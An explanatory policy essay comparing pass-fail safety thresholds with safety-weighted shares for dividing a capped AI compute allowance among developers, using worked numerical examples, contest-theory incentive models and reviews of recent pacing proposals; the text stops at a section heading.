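# Pass-fail safety thresholds versus safety-weighted shares of a capped compute allowance

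## What would be divided, and how do the two designs divide it?

AI companies need computing power, or compute, to train their models and run them for customers. A government that wanted to slow or steer AI development could legally cap the total compute that a group of developers may use in a year. It would then have to decide how much each developer gets, which could depend on how safely that developer works.

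There are two basic ways to divide a capped compute allowance. A pass mark is a safety requirement that a developer must meet to be eligible for compute. A safety-weighted share is a portion of the total that grows with the developer's safety score, a number a regulator assigns based on measured safety performance. People easily compare the two badly because a pass mark alone does not determine how much compute each developer receives.

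### Why a regulator can ration compute

Engineers measure compute in operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) or in chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ operations, and that OpenAI uses about as many each year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day. A cap on training alone would therefore leave out a very large use of compute.

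Compute is the only ingredient of AI that a regulator can physically control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with the other two technical ingredients, data and algorithms. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or a published method can copy it again for almost nothing, and the first owner still has it. A chip has a finite throughput, so the power one user takes is unavailable to everyone else. Whoever holds the chip can also stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Economists call such goods rivalrous and excludable. A scheme of shares needs both properties, because the regulator must be able to withhold compute, and there is only a need to divide it if one user's share reduces what is left for others.

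Chips are also easy to count, and large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a regulator could track new ones from the factory.

The count would still be incomplete. Sastry and colleagues note that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what is running in it. The regulator needs reports from the owner to learn that. Algorithms also improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year and a fixed ceiling gradually becomes less restrictive. Some of the metering could move into the hardware. *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre's chapter in Keep the Future Human,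 describes chips that run a licensed number of operations and then stop until they receive fresh permission. Aguirre thinks existing chips already have the features for a first version. If so, the regulator could load a developer's share onto the developer's machines.

### Two things people call a cap

Writers on AI policy use the word "cap" for a limit on each model and also for a limit on everybody's total.

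*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that limits each training run. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Aguirre proposes a far higher ceiling, starting at 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output.

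Neither rule sets a total that a government could divide. Ten companies could each train a model just under the threshold, or fifty models each, without reducing what any other company may train. The draft treaty is useful here mainly for its system of tracking chips, because a limit on total compute would need much the same system. Scher and colleagues would have governments locate existing chips through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, then track new production and check what the chips are being used for.

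Here, a "compute cap" is a limit on the total compute a group of developers may use in a period, and the "allowance" is the amount available to divide under it. The most developed example is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the scenario gives the United States a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and demand for compute is so high that permits become the expensive part of obtaining it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, presents it as a proposal, not a prediction, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

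As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have a compute cap of this kind. Current laws that mention compute tend to use it as a trigger for other duties. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it does not limit how many such models they may build.

The United States is no closer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with statutes on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. It also describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of such models on criteria it has not specified. This is a kind of gate, but it applies to releases and doesn't limit how much compute a company may use. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed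 in a weekend*, reported that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier development. Later that month, the White House signed a voluntary accord with six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants legislation to govern the pace of development, but he calls the text an early outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Other current proposals regulate how each company uses its own compute, without setting a total. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum fractions for customers and for safety research.

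### A cap needs a division rule

Under a binding cap, every extra unit of compute for one developer is a unit that another goes without. Without a cap, a developer that wants more can pay for it, and over time chipmakers build it. If the law caps compute but doesn't set a rule for allocating it, the chips go to whoever can pay. Sastry and colleagues make this point about what they call a compute quota, a legal limit on how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. Beyond pricing some buyers out, a quota by itself would not give a government any more power to select who gets chips.

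Sastry and colleagues also sketch a government "compute reserve" that would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell them or rent out time on them. The reserve could refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted, which would in effect be a pass-fail threshold. It could also fill 50 percent of every order and hold back the rest for at least six months, which would divide the chips in proportion to demand, regardless of how safe each buyer is. They reasonably worry about how much power the reserve would give the people running it.

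Emissions trading offers a longer list of division rules, by analogy only, since a tonne of carbon dioxide is a much simpler thing to regulate than an AI company. Bornstein and Bedi, who want a similar market for AI, go through the options:

- The government can auction the permits.
- It can give them away according to past emissions, scaled down by some factor below one. The trade calls this grandfathering.
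- It can start from a company's current output, say tonnes of steel, and apply a benchmark for how cleanly a plant ought to produce it. Efficient plants do well out of this.

Under the last option, the regulator can also adjust each company's result by an "assistance factor", which Bornstein and Bedi suggest setting below one for companies that broke the rules the year before. This is close to a weighted share, but their aim is to reward efficient computing, and safety is only a minor consideration.

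### The two designs, stated exactly

Take an allowance of *A* units, and let *s* stand for a developer's safety score. Under a safety-weighted share in its plainest form, each developer receives

*A* × (its own *s*) ÷ (the sum of all developers' *s*).

This formula is complete. Given the scores, it says who gets what, so a weighted share is itself a division rule.

A pass mark determines only which developers are eligible, namely those whose *s* is at or above the mark. A second rule must then split *A* among them, whether equally, by size, by auction or in some other way. Anyone who says that pass marks are fairer, harsher or easier to run than weighted shares has assumed a second rule and should say which one.

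Suppose the allowance is 100 units and four developers score 80, 70, 60 and 40. The scores add up to 250, so the first developer's weighted share is 100 × 80 ÷ 250, or 32 units. The others get 28, 24 and 16. With a pass mark of 50 and equal division among those who pass, the first three developers would get 33.3 units each and the fourth would get nothing.

Then let the third developer's score fall from 60 to 49 while the other three stay where they were.

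| Developer | Score | Weighted share | Pass mark of 50, equal parts | Weighted share after the fall | Pass mark after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 32 | 33.3 | 33.5 | 50 |
| Second | 70 | 28 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 50 |
| Third | 60, then 49 | 24 | 33.3 | 20.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 40 | 16 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |

When its score falls from 60 to 49, the third developer loses 3.5 units under weighting and all of its 33.3 units under the pass mark. The whole pass-mark loss comes at the last point, from 50 to 49. Under weighting, that point reduces the developer's share by about a third of a unit, roughly a hundredth as much. The first two developers gain under both designs without doing anything, because the allowance is fixed and they receive what the third one loses.

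The choice of division rule can matter as much as the choice of design. Suppose the four developers used 10, 20, 30 and 40 units the year before, and the allowance is divided among those that pass in proportion to that use. With the original scores and pass mark of 50, the three that pass now get 16.7, 33.3 and 50. The developer with the best safety score gets the smallest of the three portions, and the one that cleared the mark by the least gets half the allowance. The example therefore uses equal parts unless another rule is stated. It also assumes that developers cannot resell their portions. If they could, a safe developer with little use for compute would sell to a richer one, and the division would affect who gets the money more than who gets the chips.

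With weighted shares, the regulator must also choose how steeply the share rises with the score. If the regulator weights by the square of the score, the four developers get 38.8, 29.7, 21.8 and 9.7 units, and the first developer's share grows from twice the fourth's to four times. A very steep rule would give nearly everything to the top scorer. A regulator could also combine the two designs by excluding developers below a minimum score and weighting the shares of the rest.

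### Four grounds of comparison

The relevant measure of incentive strength is the marginal incentive, the extra reward a developer expects from one more unit of safety work. In the example, if the third developer raises its score from 60 to 70, it gains 2.9 units of compute under weighting and nothing under the pass mark, because it has already passed. For a developer at 49, the pass mark gives a much stronger incentive than weighting.

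Those figures take the scores as given, but the two designs also differ in how precisely the regulator must measure safety. With a pass mark, it only has to judge correctly whether each developer falls above or below 50. With weighted shares, it has to tell 60 from 70, and a given score has to mean the same thing at four different companies.

The third ground is litigation. Under a pass-fail threshold, a developer that loses a third of the national allowance by one point has a strong reason to sue. Under weighting, each point matters less, but developers have more points to dispute, and they can gain by challenging a rival's score as well as by defending their own.

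The fourth ground is the risk of rewarding paperwork. Any score relies on measurable proxies for risk, such as test results or documented procedures. A developer may therefore raise its score without lowering the risk, for example by writing fuller safety documents and changing nothing else. Either design could end up rewarding this score gaming with compute.

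## Who has proposed conditions or weights of this kind?

Current proposals for slowing AI often include pass marks but rarely safety weights. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts proposals into input limits (fewer resources, such as compute, for AI development), safety gates (standards a developer must meet before going further) and speed limits (only so much progress at a time). A pass mark is a safety gate. A safety-weighted share doesn't fit neatly into any one category, because it is an input limit whose size depends on a safety test.

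Most of the proposed pass-fail thresholds determine when a developer may train or release a model, while the market determines how much compute each developer gets.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing the most advanced AI development in the United States. The first is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. The second would reserve minimum fractions of each company's compute for customers and for safety research. The third would stop companies from using their newest models for AI research, perhaps until nine months after training. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, which the group considered the best option if a government could run it competently.

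The ceiling is a pass-fail threshold. The government would require companies to give several outside risk assessors about as much access as an employee has. Each assessor would estimate how likely the company's operations were to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

The weights can decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for next month at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 percent. With equal weights the average is 1.1 percent, which is above a ceiling of 1 percent, so the company fails. If the third assessor counts for a fifth and the others for two fifths each, the average is 0.96 percent and the company passes. Using the same weights for every company makes it harder to favour one, but someone still has to choose them.

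The AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling on the risk that AI irreversibly takes control from humans is about 1 percent per company per month. The calculation covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. In the example, the assessors expect this period to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of such a takeover. They think regulation could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each carry the same monthly risk *r* for 18 months, or 54 company-months in total, the chance of avoiding a takeover is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. Setting this to 60 percent, to match the 40 percent risk, gives an *r* of 0.94 percent, or roughly 1 percent.

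That figure depends heavily on its inputs. If regulation lengthened the period to 30 months, the same 40 percent total would allow only 0.57 percent per company-month. Because the ceiling applies to each company separately, a fourth company running at 0.94 percent for 18 months would raise the total from 40 to 49 percent. The AI Futures Project would set the actual maximum above the average, since the early months are probably safer than the later ones. It acknowledges that even 1 percent is enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

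Nobody yet produces the numbers needed to apply this pass mark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a risk report on several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no quantitative estimates.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much delay such a ceiling could cause. Gan's scenario borrows the AI Futures Project's judgments, so its numbers are only illustrative. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling permits. A company that put all its compute into safety research would need about 17 months to close that gap, and it would also need time for the development itself. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which gives Gan a limit of 30 months for the whole period. If safety research were less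 than about 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A government might then relax the pass mark because too few companies could reach it in time.

The group has moved away from the idea for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the group's blog, Westover (2026) argues against making development depend on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

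### Minimum fractions that apply to everyone

The second August option would require each company to spend at least, say, 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. Up to 5 percent would remain for capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. This option is easy to mistake for a safety weight because it also concerns portions of compute.

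These floors are the same for every company, however safe it is. A company with 40 units of compute would use 28 for customers, 10 for safety and 2 for capability research. A company with 10 units would use 7, 2.5 and 0.5. The larger company still has four times as much for each use, and neither can get more compute by becoming safer. The AI Futures Project considers this uniformity an advantage because a government can't easily use the floors to punish a company it dislikes.

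The floors would still cut capability research heavily. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes a company that spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety. Moving to the proposed floors would change those shares to 5, 70 and 25 percent. Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so with a tenth of its former compute, capability research would run at roughly a third of its former speed for a model of the same ability.

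The publication requirement exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that did capability research with its safety portion would pay for the compute and have to share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start this floor at about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a more direct version for the same group in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would cap capability research at 15 percent, and auditors would check compliance against companies' disclosures of their compute use.

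A regulator with a fixed compute allowance could combine the floors with either design. A pass mark or weighted share would help determine the size of each developer's portion, and the floors would control how the developer uses it.

### Power to block a model

The most prominent pass-fail thresholds are in Amodei's November essay, which outlines five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and "pacing the frontier". He rejects stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable.

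*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would check that its safety practices worked as described. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

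The last element, pacing the frontier, would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This pass mark rises with the capability of a developer's models, so a company that doesn't train more capable models never has to meet a higher one. In the four-developer example, by contrast, the pass mark is 50 for every developer.

Amodei's gates apply to models, so a company whose model fails one keeps all its chips and can use them to serve customers or train something less dangerous. For the gates to work as a pass-fail threshold for compute, a legislator would have to add a rule that a company with a blocked model loses some or all of its share, and Amodei doesn't suggest one.

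Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, however safe the model was.

The November outline goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June because it extends the government's blocking power to training and internal use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for each frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator. Quartz (2026) reported that the June rules would let the government block or delay deployments and would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For the rules to apply, the developer would also need to have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

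Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. Lifland also thinks that the government should be able to block models, but that disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

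Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's premise that the right choices can make the risks very small, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could pass every test in the outline and still be dangerous. He does agree with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from liability.

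OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested voluntary limits similar to the capability thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how each lab would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that this measure does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code.

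*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an earlier proposal, comes closest to a pass-fail threshold for using compute at all. It proposes that only developers that submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems, with extra scrutiny starting at about 10²⁶ operations.

### Permits that go further for safer developers

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) is the clearest proposal for a safety weight. It suggests capping the total compute for high-stakes training runs and making developers hold permits for what they use. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer, which would scale the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Developers could trade permits, and the regulator would rely on random audits and escalating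 penalties.

Suppose the regulator issues 50 permits and gives 25 to each of two developers. The safer one has a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 0.8 permits per unit of compute and can use 25 ÷ 0.8 = 31.25 units. The other developer has a multiplier of 1.25 and can use 25 ÷ 1.25 = 20 units.

Together the two developers use 51.25 units of compute, although the regulator issued only 50 permits. The cap therefore limits risk-adjusted compute (each developer's compute times its multiplier) rather than physical compute. To hold the physical total at 50, the regulator would have to raise both multipliers by 2.5 percent, to 0.82 and about 1.28. This correction works only while each developer holds 25 permits.

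| Who holds the 50 permits | Safer developer's compute | Other developer's compute | Physical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 each, original multipliers | 31.25 | 20 | 51.25 |
| 25 each, normalised multipliers | 30.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Safer developer buys all, original multipliers | 62.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Other developer buys all, original multipliers | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Whether the changing total is a problem depends on how accurately the multipliers reflect the risk of each unit of compute. If they are accurate, a cap on risk-adjusted compute is better, because total compute can grow only as the work becomes safer. If developers merely learn to score well, physical compute and risk both grow. With 25 permits each and a multiplier of 0.8, the two developers could use 62.5 units between them.

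Normalising the multipliers also means that any developer's gain comes out of somebody else's portion, whereas with fixed multipliers the safer developer can lower its own multiplier without taking anything from the other. If developers have equal numbers of permits, normalised multipliers work out the same as a weighted share, with 1 divided by the multiplier as the safety score.

Christoph also mentions auctions, where the weight would change the price each developer pays for compute. If a permit costs $100, a unit of compute costs the safer developer $80 in permits and the other $125. A rich developer with a low multiplier could still outbid a safer one, but it would need about 39 permits to get the 31.25 units that the safer developer gets from 25.

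Christoph acknowledges several difficulties, such as deciding which training runs count as high-stakes and stopping developers from splitting large runs into small ones. The scheme also leaves out compute used to serve customers.

### An allowance formula with room for a safety factor

Bornstein and Bedi do roughly the reverse. Their cap-and-trade scheme covers only the compute that serves users, because they think a cap on development would be unrealistic and would harm research. Since the aim is energy efficiency, the formula has no term for safety:

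allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of operations the company performs for users, and the benchmark is the energy an operation should need. The number of operations the company may perform is its allowance divided by the energy it actually needs per operation.

For example, two companies that each have an output of 100, a benchmark of 0.9 and an assistance factor of 1 would each receive 90 allowances. If the first needs 0.75 units of energy per operation, it can perform 120 operations. If the second needs 1.2, it can perform 75. For both to stay at 100 operations, the second must buy 30 allowances, and the first has only 15 to sell.

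The formula doesn't fix the total number of allowances in advance, since companies with more output receive more. A government that wanted a compute cap would have to scale every company's allocation to fit it.

A regulator could most naturally include the safety score in the assistance factor. Bornstein and Bedi already suggest setting this factor above one for companies that use clean energy, and below one for those that use fossil fuels or act monopolistically. But a company's efficiency would still affect how many operations it could perform. Suppose the efficient company is less safe and gets a factor of 0.8, while the inefficient one gets 1.2. They can then perform 96 and 90 operations respectively, so the less safe company stays ahead. If the regulator counted allowances in operations instead of energy, the same factors would give them 80 and 120.

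Trading weakens a safety factor in this position much more. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company gains from extra operations at a diminishing rate, pays a running cost *a* for each one, and can buy or sell permission for one at a price *b*. With *k* describing how quickly the gains diminish, it chooses to use

(*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

operations. The company's allowance doesn't appear in this expression. If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the company uses 5 operations (in arbitrary units), compared with 10 if there were no scheme. Given permission for 6, it sells 1. If a better safety score raises that to 8, it still uses 5 and sells 3. So the safety factor earns the company money but no extra compute.

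Christoph's multiplier would keep some of its effect in the same model, because it changes the number of permits a developer needs for each operation rather than the number it receives at the start. The price *b* becomes *b* times the multiplier, so a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 uses about 5.4 operations and one with 1.25 uses about 4.6. A regulator that allows trading and wants safer developers to end up with more compute should therefore apply the weight to the compute developers use.

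## Which design gives developers more reason to improve safety?

A well-set pass mark can get developers to do more safety work than a plain weighted share can. But to set it well, the regulator needs to know roughly what that work costs developers, and a badly set mark can lead to less safety work than weighting would.

A simple model shows why. Let the whole allowance be worth *V* to the developers, and let each point of safety score cost a developer *c*. A score of zero represents the safety work a developer would have done anyway, so the scale differs from the earlier example, where scores ran from 40 to 80. Each developer tries to maximise the value of its compute minus the cost of its safety work. Assume for now that every point reflects a real reduction in risk and, as before, that developers can't resell compute. The numerical examples use four developers, with *V* equal to 100 and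 *c* equal to 1.

### A pass mark with a perfect score

Suppose the regulator measures every score exactly and divides the allowance equally among the developers that pass. As before, a developer earns compute by reaching the pass mark, and further points earn it nothing more. Each developer therefore either does just enough to pass or does nothing extra and gets no compute. It passes if its portion is worth more than *c* times the mark.

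With a mark of 10, all four developers pass. Each spends 10 on safety and gets compute worth 25, a gain of 15, so the regulator could have set a higher mark. With a mark of 25, each developer breaks even. With a mark of 30, all four can't pass without a loss, because each would spend 30 and get compute worth 25. Three can, because each then gets compute worth 33.3. The model doesn't determine which developer stays out, and if all four spend 30 in the hope that another will give up, each loses 5.

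Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar result in a more complex market, where one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. Minimum safety rules raise safety investment, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Without a rule, the provider may invest too little, because the businesses don't fully pay for the benefit they get from its safety work. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output or bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

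Under a compute cap, a developer's exit also leaves more for the others, so a stricter mark concentrates compute without reducing the total.

### A share in proportion to the score

Economists have a standard model for the weighted share. In 1980 Gordon Tullock analysed a contest in which people spend money to win a political favour, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. *An Introduction to Contests* points out that the same formula can describe how a prize is divided. With safety scores in place of spending, it gives each developer's share of the compute allowance.

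Let a developer score *s* while the others score *S* in total. Its compute is worth *V* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *S*), and its safety work costs *c* × *s*. One more point brings it about

*V* × *S* ÷ (*s* + *S*)².

The developer keeps adding points until this gain falls to *c*. If all *n* developers are alike, they all stop at the same score, so *S* is (*n* − 1) × *s*. Putting that into the formula and solving for *s* gives

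*s* = (*n* − 1) × *V* ÷ (*n*² × *c*).

With four developers, each reaches 3 × 100 ÷ 16 = 18.75 points, for a total of 75. Each gets compute worth 25, the same as under equal division, and has 6.25 left after spending 18.75 on safety work.

As more developers compete, each puts in less effort, but their total effort rises. Two developers would reach 25 points each and ten would reach 9 each, so the total rises from 50 to 90. The drop in individual effort is smaller if each further point costs more than the last. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) derives the case in which costs rise with the square of effort, where the factor that depends on the number of developers appears under a square root. Going from four developers to ten then reduces each one's effort by about 31 percent, compared with 52 percent when every point costs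 the same.

### Where the mark has to be

| Rule | Developers that do the work | Points each | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 10 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Pass mark of 25 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Pass mark of 30 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Pass mark of 40 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Weighted share | 4 | 18.75 | 75 |

Any pass mark between 18.75 and 25 leads every developer to improve safety more than weighting does. A developer that misses the mark loses its entire share of the compute allowance, so it has reason to keep improving until it passes. Under weighting, each extra safety point is worth less than the one before, so the developer stops while it is still making a profit.

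The totals in the table can mislead because a developer that drops out has no compute. With a mark of 30, all the compute in use belongs to developers with 30 points, which could well be safer than four developers with 25 points each. But there would be one fewer developer, and the other three would have more power.

The range from 18.75 to 25 holds only when a point costs 1, and the regulator may not know that. Suppose it sets a mark of 20 on that assumption:

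| True cost per point | Weighted share | Pass mark of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 points each | 20 points each |
| 1 | 18.75 points each | 20 points each |
| 2 | 9.4 points each | Two developers reach 20, two drop out |

If safety work costs less than the regulator expected, developers pass the threshold easily and stop, whereas a weighted share would have led them to do nearly twice as much. If it costs more, half the developers lose their compute. A weighted share adjusts automatically, because developers spend the same total whatever safety work costs and only the points they earn change. The regulator faces a similar problem with *V*, which depends on how much money developers can make from compute that year.

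### When the score is partly luck

No regulator will measure safety exactly. A developer's score depends partly on which tests the evaluators run and who grades them, so a developer whose actual safety is just above the threshold can fail, and one just below it can pass.

When luck affects test scores, one more point of real safety raises a developer's chance of passing. The increase equals the probability density of the luck at the developer's distance from the mark, which measures how thickly the developer's possible scores cluster around the mark. The incentive to add that point is this density multiplied by the value of passing.

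The formula comes from the economics of pay. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) studied workers who compete for a higher wage and whose output is their skill plus luck. Their incentive to build skill is the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay, times the probability density of a tie. Lazear and Rosen note that trying to beat a fixed standard has the same incentive effects as trying to beat another player.

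Suppose a pass is worth 25 no matter how many other developers pass, and luck in the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two thirds of scores then land within 5 points of a developer's true level.

| Distance of the true level from the mark | Value of one more point |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0 |
| 5 points | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 0.27 |
| 15 points | 0.02 |
| 20 points | 0.0007 |

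If the effort needed to gain a point is valued at 1, extra work under a pass-fail threshold is worthwhile only within about 6 points of the threshold. A developer far above it has no reason to improve, and one far below can't gain unless it improves enough to pass. Under the weighted share, the value of a point falls gradually as a developer's score rises. If the other three developers each score 18.75, a point is worth 1.8 to a developer at zero and 0.6 to one at 40.

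A little luck leads developers to aim above the mark. With a mark of 15, each would aim for about 21 points, to pass 88 percent of the time. That is more than weighting achieves, even though the mark looks lenient. If the standard deviation of the luck were only 1, they would aim for about 17. But if it rises to 10, even a developer exactly at the mark gains slightly less than 1 from an extra point that costs 1, so no developer does any extra work and passing depends on luck.

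Developers that have made no effort also have a reason to apply, because they might pass by luck. With a standard deviation of 5 and a mark of 10, an idle developer would pass about 2 percent of the time, so applying is worth nearly 0.6. An application fee of 1 would deter it and still leave a developer that does the work with a profit of about 5. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when fees and licences of this general kind can exclude every provider that breaks a rule without excluding any that comply. The condition is that no random mixture of failing models may look like a passing one.

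A rule that requires a pass on every checklist item often breaks this condition. Say the regulator runs two tests and requires 60 on both. One model scores 90 and 50, and another scores 50 and 90, so both fail. A company that answers each user with one of the two at random would average 70 on both tests and pass. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent this by failing all such mixtures, but would then reject some companies that comply.

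Laboratory evidence on luck and effort applies here only by analogy. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, had 144 students compete in pairs for a prize. Each student chose and paid for a level of effort, which a computer multiplied by a random number to determine performance. In one version the better performer took the whole prize, and in another the two shared it in proportion to performance.

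| Contest | Luck | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| Winner takes all | High | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Proportional shares | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 |
| Proportional shares | High | 31.1 | 42.4 |

The students put more effort into competing for the all-or-nothing prize at both levels of luck, but that effort fell by about 18 percent when luck increased, compared with 6 percent for proportional shares. They also tried considerably harder for proportional shares than the theory predicts, so the simple model may understate what weighting can achieve. These results may not carry over to AI companies, because the contest had only one winner, whereas everyone can meet a pass mark, and the students were playing for about $25.

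Lazear and Rosen found that pay per unit of output, a contest between workers and a fixed standard can all produce the efficient amount of effort from workers who don't mind risk, if the employer sets the amounts correctly. The practical differences come from what the employer can observe. Unlike an employer, a regulator with a capped allowance can't increase the total reward when everyone works harder.

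### Developers with different costs

So far all four developers have been equally good at safety work. In reality some have better researchers or models that are easier to make safe, so a point costs them less. Keep three developers at a cost of 1 per point and raise the cost of the fourth. Under the weighted share, this happens:

| Fourth developer's cost per point | Points for each of the others | Points for the fourth | Total |
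|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 75 |
| 1.25 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 70.6 |
| 1.5 or more | 22.2 | 0 | 66.7 |

In this model, a weighted share does not give every developer a reason to improve. If the other three developers each have 22.2 points, the fourth would gain about 1.5 from its first point. It gives up if the effort of earning a point outweighs that gain. Contest theorists call this the discouragement effect.

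A low pass mark can keep such a developer in. If its points cost 2 each, it spends 24 to reach a mark of 12 and gets compute worth 25. But the other three then do only 12 points of work each instead of 22.2. The regulator has to decide whether it cares more about the weakest developer or about the rest.

The complete collapse happens only if every point costs the same. If the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive, even a weak developer always makes some. When one contestant's costs are twice the other's, the formulas in *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests* imply a split of about 59 to 41 if the cost per point rises, compared with 67 to 33 if it is constant.

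Weighting also discourages weak competitors less than all-or-nothing rewards do. *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an earlier experiment in which proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize. Weaker entrants were less discouraged, and stronger ones performed as well as they did for the single prize. This is again an analogy, but it suggests that all-or-nothing rewards get more effort mainly when competitors are well matched.

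A pass mark motivates different developers depending on how high it is. *Sorting and Grading* (2022), a model of schools, shows that the pass-fail rule that best motivates a student depends on the student's ability, so different groups may need different rules. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds that stronger players try harder than weaker ones when only the winner gets a prize, but less hard when everyone except the loser gets one. A lenient mark that excludes one developer in four resembles the second situation, so it could give the most capable developers, whose models may be the most dangerous, the least reason to work on safety.

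Finer grades don't always draw more effort. In *Optimal grading contests*, Goel (2022) looked for the grading scheme that gets the most effort from people who know their own ability. The best scheme always identifies the top performer, but it may rank everyone else or lump them together, depending on how ability varies in the group. In some cases, it needs at most three grades.

### Steeper weights

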